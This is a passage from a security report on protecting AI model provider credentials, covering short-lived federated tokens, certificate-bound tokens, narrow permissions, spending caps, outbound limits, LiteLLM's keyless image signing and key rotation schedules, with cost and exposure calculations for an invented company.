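1. An administrator registers the identity provider with Anthropic and writes a rule that sets which programs may get a token and what it allows.
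2. The identity provider gives the gateway a signed identity token.
3. The gateway sends this to Anthropic, which checks the signature and the rule.
4. Anthropic returns an access token, which lasts an hour by default.
5. The gateway uses the access token for its requests and repeats the exchange shortly before it expires.

The gateway's settings then contain no Claude key. In Microsoft's LiteLLM case, the intruder searched those settings for keys. With this setup, the intruder would have had to look for a token that soon expired.

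### What a short lifetime changes

If a token lasts for a time *L* and a thief copies it at a random moment, it has half its lifetime left on average:

$$E[\text{time left}] = \frac{L}{2}$$

A one-hour token stolen at a random point in its life works for another 30 minutes on average. A static key that a thief copies on day 1 and the company revokes on day 24 works for 23 days, about 1,100 times as long.

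A fast thief could still run up a $62,500 bill in half an hour at $125,000 an hour, the highest rate among the cases described earlier. But many thieves wait, and one-hour tokens would have expired long before thieves made heavy use of the two stolen keys that Wiz tracked.

The average of 30 minutes assumes the intruder has left the server. An intruder who is still there can request new tokens the same way the gateway does. On Google Cloud, for example, a machine gets its identity token from an internal service called the metadata server. Anthropic's *Use WIF with Google Cloud* explains that any machine with access to that service can request a token, so an intruder who can run commands on the machine usually can too.

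Suppose the invented company had disconnected its gateway on day 17, when it detected the intruder:

| What the intruder has | When access to the models ends | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A static key | When staff revoke it on day 24 | 23 days |
| One-hour tokens and continued access to the gateway | Within an hour of the disconnection on day 17 | 16 days |
| A one-hour token copied on day 1, but no further access | Within an hour | 30 minutes on average |

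In the middle case, short lifetimes save the seven days of clean-up but none of the 16 days of dwell time.

A thief can also steal the identity token and exchange it elsewhere. Anthropic limits the resulting access to twice the identity token's remaining lifetime, with a minimum of one minute, so a token with 10 minutes left yields at most 20 minutes of access. A static credential that can obtain new identity tokens is a bigger problem, and Anthropic's *Authentication* warns that one can undermine the whole arrangement. A team should look for such credentials before assuming that stolen access will expire.

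Some tokens cannot be revoked, so access ends only when they expire. Anthropic's *Token reference* describes one such type, which Claude uses to reach a customer's gateway and which expires within 10 minutes.

### Tokens that need a private key

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. A bound token works only with a private key held by the program using it. The issuer puts a fingerprint of the matching public key in the token. With each request, the program proves it has the private key, either by signing a short message or by presenting a certificate when it connects. The service rejects the request if the key doesn't match the fingerprint.

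Curity's *Harden OAuth Client Credentials with SPIFFE X509 SVIDs*, a software vendor's guide, explains that someone who intercepts a token bound to a certificate can't use it. Tokens can also be bound with a signing method called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), which NIST expects to help against many kinds of token theft. Binding protects a token that ends up in a log or support ticket, but it does much less against an intruder on the server, who can use the matching private key there and may be able to copy it.

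OpenAI supports a weaker arrangement, in which a company can require a certificate with every request in addition to the usual key or token, according to OpenAI's *Mutual TLS*. But OpenAI checks the two separately, and its *Workload identity token exchange* confirms that the token isn't bound to the certificate. A thief could therefore combine a token from one program with an accepted certificate from another.

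OpenAI also doesn't check lists of revoked certificates during the exchange, so a company whose certificate is stolen has to change its settings at OpenAI as well as revoke the certificate at its issuer. Google Cloud's *Configure certificate-based access for Workload Identity Federation* describes a stricter option for Google Cloud's own services, which ties the whole login process to a trusted program.

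### Narrow permissions and separate keys

A temporary token can still carry broad permissions. By default, Anthropic gives it the same access as an ordinary API key for that workspace, a section of the customer's account. According to Anthropic's *WIF reference*, this covers every function in the workspace except administration. At OpenAI, a token gets all the permissions of the service account behind it unless an administrator restricts it further.

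The rule for issuing tokens also has to be narrow. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* recommends a separate identity for each program and exact matches instead of broad patterns. If a rule accepts every branch of a code repository, anyone who can add a branch and run a job from it can get a token. If it accepts only the main branch, they would also have to get past the review of changes to that branch.

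Permission to create credentials is especially dangerous, because an intruder can use an hour of access to make a key that lasts for months. AWS (2025) announced that administrators can now control which types of API key people create on Amazon's Bedrock service and how long the keys last. Banning long-term keys would prevent this, provided that the intruder can't change the ban.

If each project has its own key, a company can revoke a leaked key without stopping every application. Google Cloud's *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys* adds that separate keys make suspicious use easier to investigate. But an intruder who can read the invented company's gateway gets all 12 provider keys at once. Separate keys limit what an intruder can steal only if they are stored on different machines.

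Anthropic and Google also let customers restrict a key to chosen network addresses. This restriction would have blocked the first tests of the keys in Wiz's study, because the thief ran them from a home internet connection. An intruder on the gateway could still send requests from the gateway's permitted address.

### What model providers support

Anthropic's temporary tokens work with its whole API, according to the company's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*. OpenAI's don't work for administrative functions, which still need a static admin key. OpenAI also supports only certain identity providers, and its version for the coding agent Codex is in beta.

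For Bedrock, AWS's *API keys* recommends short-term keys in production and long-term keys only for exploration. AWS explains that a short-term key has its creator's permissions and works in a single region. A thief therefore couldn't use it in several regions.

| Service | Temporary credential | Longest lifetime | Where a static key is still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Federated token | 24 hours | Programs with no suitable identity provider |
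| OpenAI's API | Federated token | 1 hour | Administration, a few other functions, and unsupported identity providers |
| Amazon Bedrock | Short-term key | 12 hours | None in production, on Amazon's advice |
| Google's Gemini API | None in its key guide | Not applicable | Programs that follow the guide |

Google lists only API keys in that guide. It planned to stop accepting its older "standard" keys in September 2026 and replace them with "authorization" keys. Each authorization key belongs to a service account and works only with the Gemini API by default, and Google can block the leaked ones it detects more quickly. These keys are safer than standard keys but still static. Google's checklist for a leaked key tells customers to install a replacement before disabling the leaked key, which gives a thief more time to use it.

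Availability can also depend on the price plan. According to OpenRouter's *Workload identity federation*, only Business and Enterprise customers can use the feature. None of these services replaces the gateway's own master key, its 300 user keys or its database password.

A company can set up temporary tokens and still be using a static key without noticing. Anthropic's software libraries, for example, use an API key from the program's settings even when a federated token is available. Anthropic therefore tells customers to check which credential is in use, remove the old key from every setting and then revoke it.

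### Spending caps and outbound limits

METR couldn't set a spending limit on its stolen key. Google now offers monthly caps for each Gemini project, but Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* warns of a delay of about 10 minutes, during which the customer pays for any excess. At the highest rate reported earlier, the excess would be:

$$\$125{,}000 \times \frac{10}{60} \approx \$20{,}800$$

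At the three-person team's rate of $1,710 an hour, the same delay costs about $285. A cap is therefore very effective against most of the thefts described earlier, and only the fastest still result in a large bill.

Spend caps in Google Cloud's billing system have two other gaps, which follow from the limits described in *Manage spend cap budgets*. Each cap covers one service in one project, so it doesn't limit a thief who can turn on another service. It also resets on the first of the month, so a thief active before and after that date can use two months' allowance.

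When spending reaches the cap, Google Cloud pauses the service for legitimate programs as well. If the invented company had $1,200 left under its cap, a thief spending $1,710 an hour would use that up in 42 minutes, and the company's own applications would stop. Putting each application in a separate project with its own cap would limit the outage to one application.

Spending caps can also block legitimate requests when no credentials have been stolen. In a forum post, *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a customer reports about 15 hours of blocked requests after spending less than half the limit. This is one unverified complaint, but a hospital or payment system should have another way to reach a model.

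Limiting outbound traffic makes it harder for an intruder to get credentials off the server. A gateway needs to contact only its model providers and a few other services, so a firewall can block everything else. The firewall has to cover every type of traffic, since an intruder may have several ways to send out stolen keys. A limit on outbound data can similarly slow the theft of model weights.

An intruder could still get data past the firewall by uploading it to their own account at a permitted provider. An agent that browses the web can't work with a short list of permitted sites, so it is better to run it on a separate machine with as few credentials as possible.

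### LiteLLM's move to keyless signing

Software makers sign container images so that users can check who published them. LiteLLM signed its images with stored private keys until November 2026. It replaced one key with another on 23 October, two days after the poisoned release. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* tells users to trust the old key's signatures only on images published before that release.

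On 15 November LiteLLM switched to keyless signing. Each run of its release workflow now gets a short-lived certificate from Sigstore, a public signing service. The certificate identifies the workflow, and a public log records the signature. LiteLLM no longer stores a signing key that an intruder could copy and use to sign malicious images months later. Staff can also search the log for signatures they don't recognise.

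But the signature shows only that an image came from LiteLLM's release workflow. Keyless signing would not have stopped the poisoned October release, because the workflow would have received a valid certificate and signed the malicious version as before.

LiteLLM had already stopped using long-lived credentials to publish its Python packages, but this didn't prevent that release either. To stop an intruder at that stage, a project must require an approval that the intruder can't give, such as one from a device they don't control.

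LiteLLM tells users to check signatures against the exact workflow, because a loose pattern might accept a signature from another one. Users who still accept the stored key alongside the new certificates should remove it once they no longer run older releases. Some tools also need replacing, such as Google Cloud's Binary Authorization, which can block unsigned images but can't check LiteLLM's keyless signatures.

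### When the token service fails

Programs that depend on temporary tokens stop working if they can't renew them. Anthropic's software libraries first try to renew a token two minutes before it expires. If that fails, they keep using the old token until 30 seconds before expiry and then report an error.

A program with one-hour tokens therefore renews every 58 minutes and can tolerate a failure of 1.5 minutes. If the programs renew at evenly spread times, the share that fails during a 20-minute outage is:

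$$\frac{20 - 1.5}{60 - 2} \approx 32\%$$

| Token lifetime | Average time left after theft | Programs that fail in a 20-minute outage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | All |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 32% |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 1% |

An hour is a reasonable default token lifetime for most programs. A very short lifetime makes more sense for a token that can read a secret store than for one that only sends prompts.

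Temporary tokens also make the identity provider a more valuable target. Someone who steals the provider's signing key can forge identity tokens for any program that relies on the provider. OpenAI caches the provider's public keys for 10 minutes, so it may accept forged tokens for that long after the provider withdraws the stolen key. If an administrator uploaded the public keys by hand, OpenAI will accept those keys until someone replaces them.

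A small company with one or two programs may not want to maintain all this. A static key with an expiry date, an address restriction and a spending cap gives it much of the protection for less work.

### Scheduled rotation or rotation after exposure

NIST's current *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues) forbid services from making users change passwords on a schedule, but require them to force a change if there is evidence of compromise. People who have to change a password often make a small, predictable alteration to the old one. This objection to scheduled changes doesn't apply to API keys, which are random strings.

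For machine credentials, the NIST draft *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) suggests automatically rotating the keys that sign tokens and having a way to revoke individual tokens, according to *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis* (Łaskawiec, 2026). Anthropic also advises customers to rotate API keys periodically.

The benefit of a schedule depends on how soon the company would revoke the key anyway. If it would do so *T* days after the theft and it rotates keys every *P* days, a thief has access on average for:

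$$T - \frac{T^2}{2P} \quad \text{if } T \le P, \qquad \frac{P}{2} \quad \text{if } T > P$$

The table uses the 23 days from the example and four hours of work to replace 12 keys.

| Scheduled rotation | Average access after a theft | Staff time per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 days | None |
| Every 90 days | 20 days | 16 hours |
| Every 30 days | 14 days | 49 hours |
| Every 7 days | 3.5 days | 209 hours |

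A 90-day rotation schedule saves only three days here, and only if the intruder can't read the new keys. It helps much more when nobody responds to a leak. It would have cancelled LiteLLM's exposed Agent Platform key by 25 August at the latest, more than six weeks before the attacker used it.

GitGuardian's figures on old leaks suggest that many owners never act, but they don't show how many thefts a schedule would prevent.

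A company should replace a credential as soon as it suspects exposure. Scheduled replacement is a backstop for static keys it can't eliminate. Setting an expiry date when creating a key is more reliable than a calendar reminder. Anthropic offers preset expiry periods from 3 hours to 30 days, and an organisation can set a maximum that removes the option of "Never". If the employee who opened the invented company's trial account had chosen 30 days, the forgotten key on the test server would have stopped working almost two years before the break-in.
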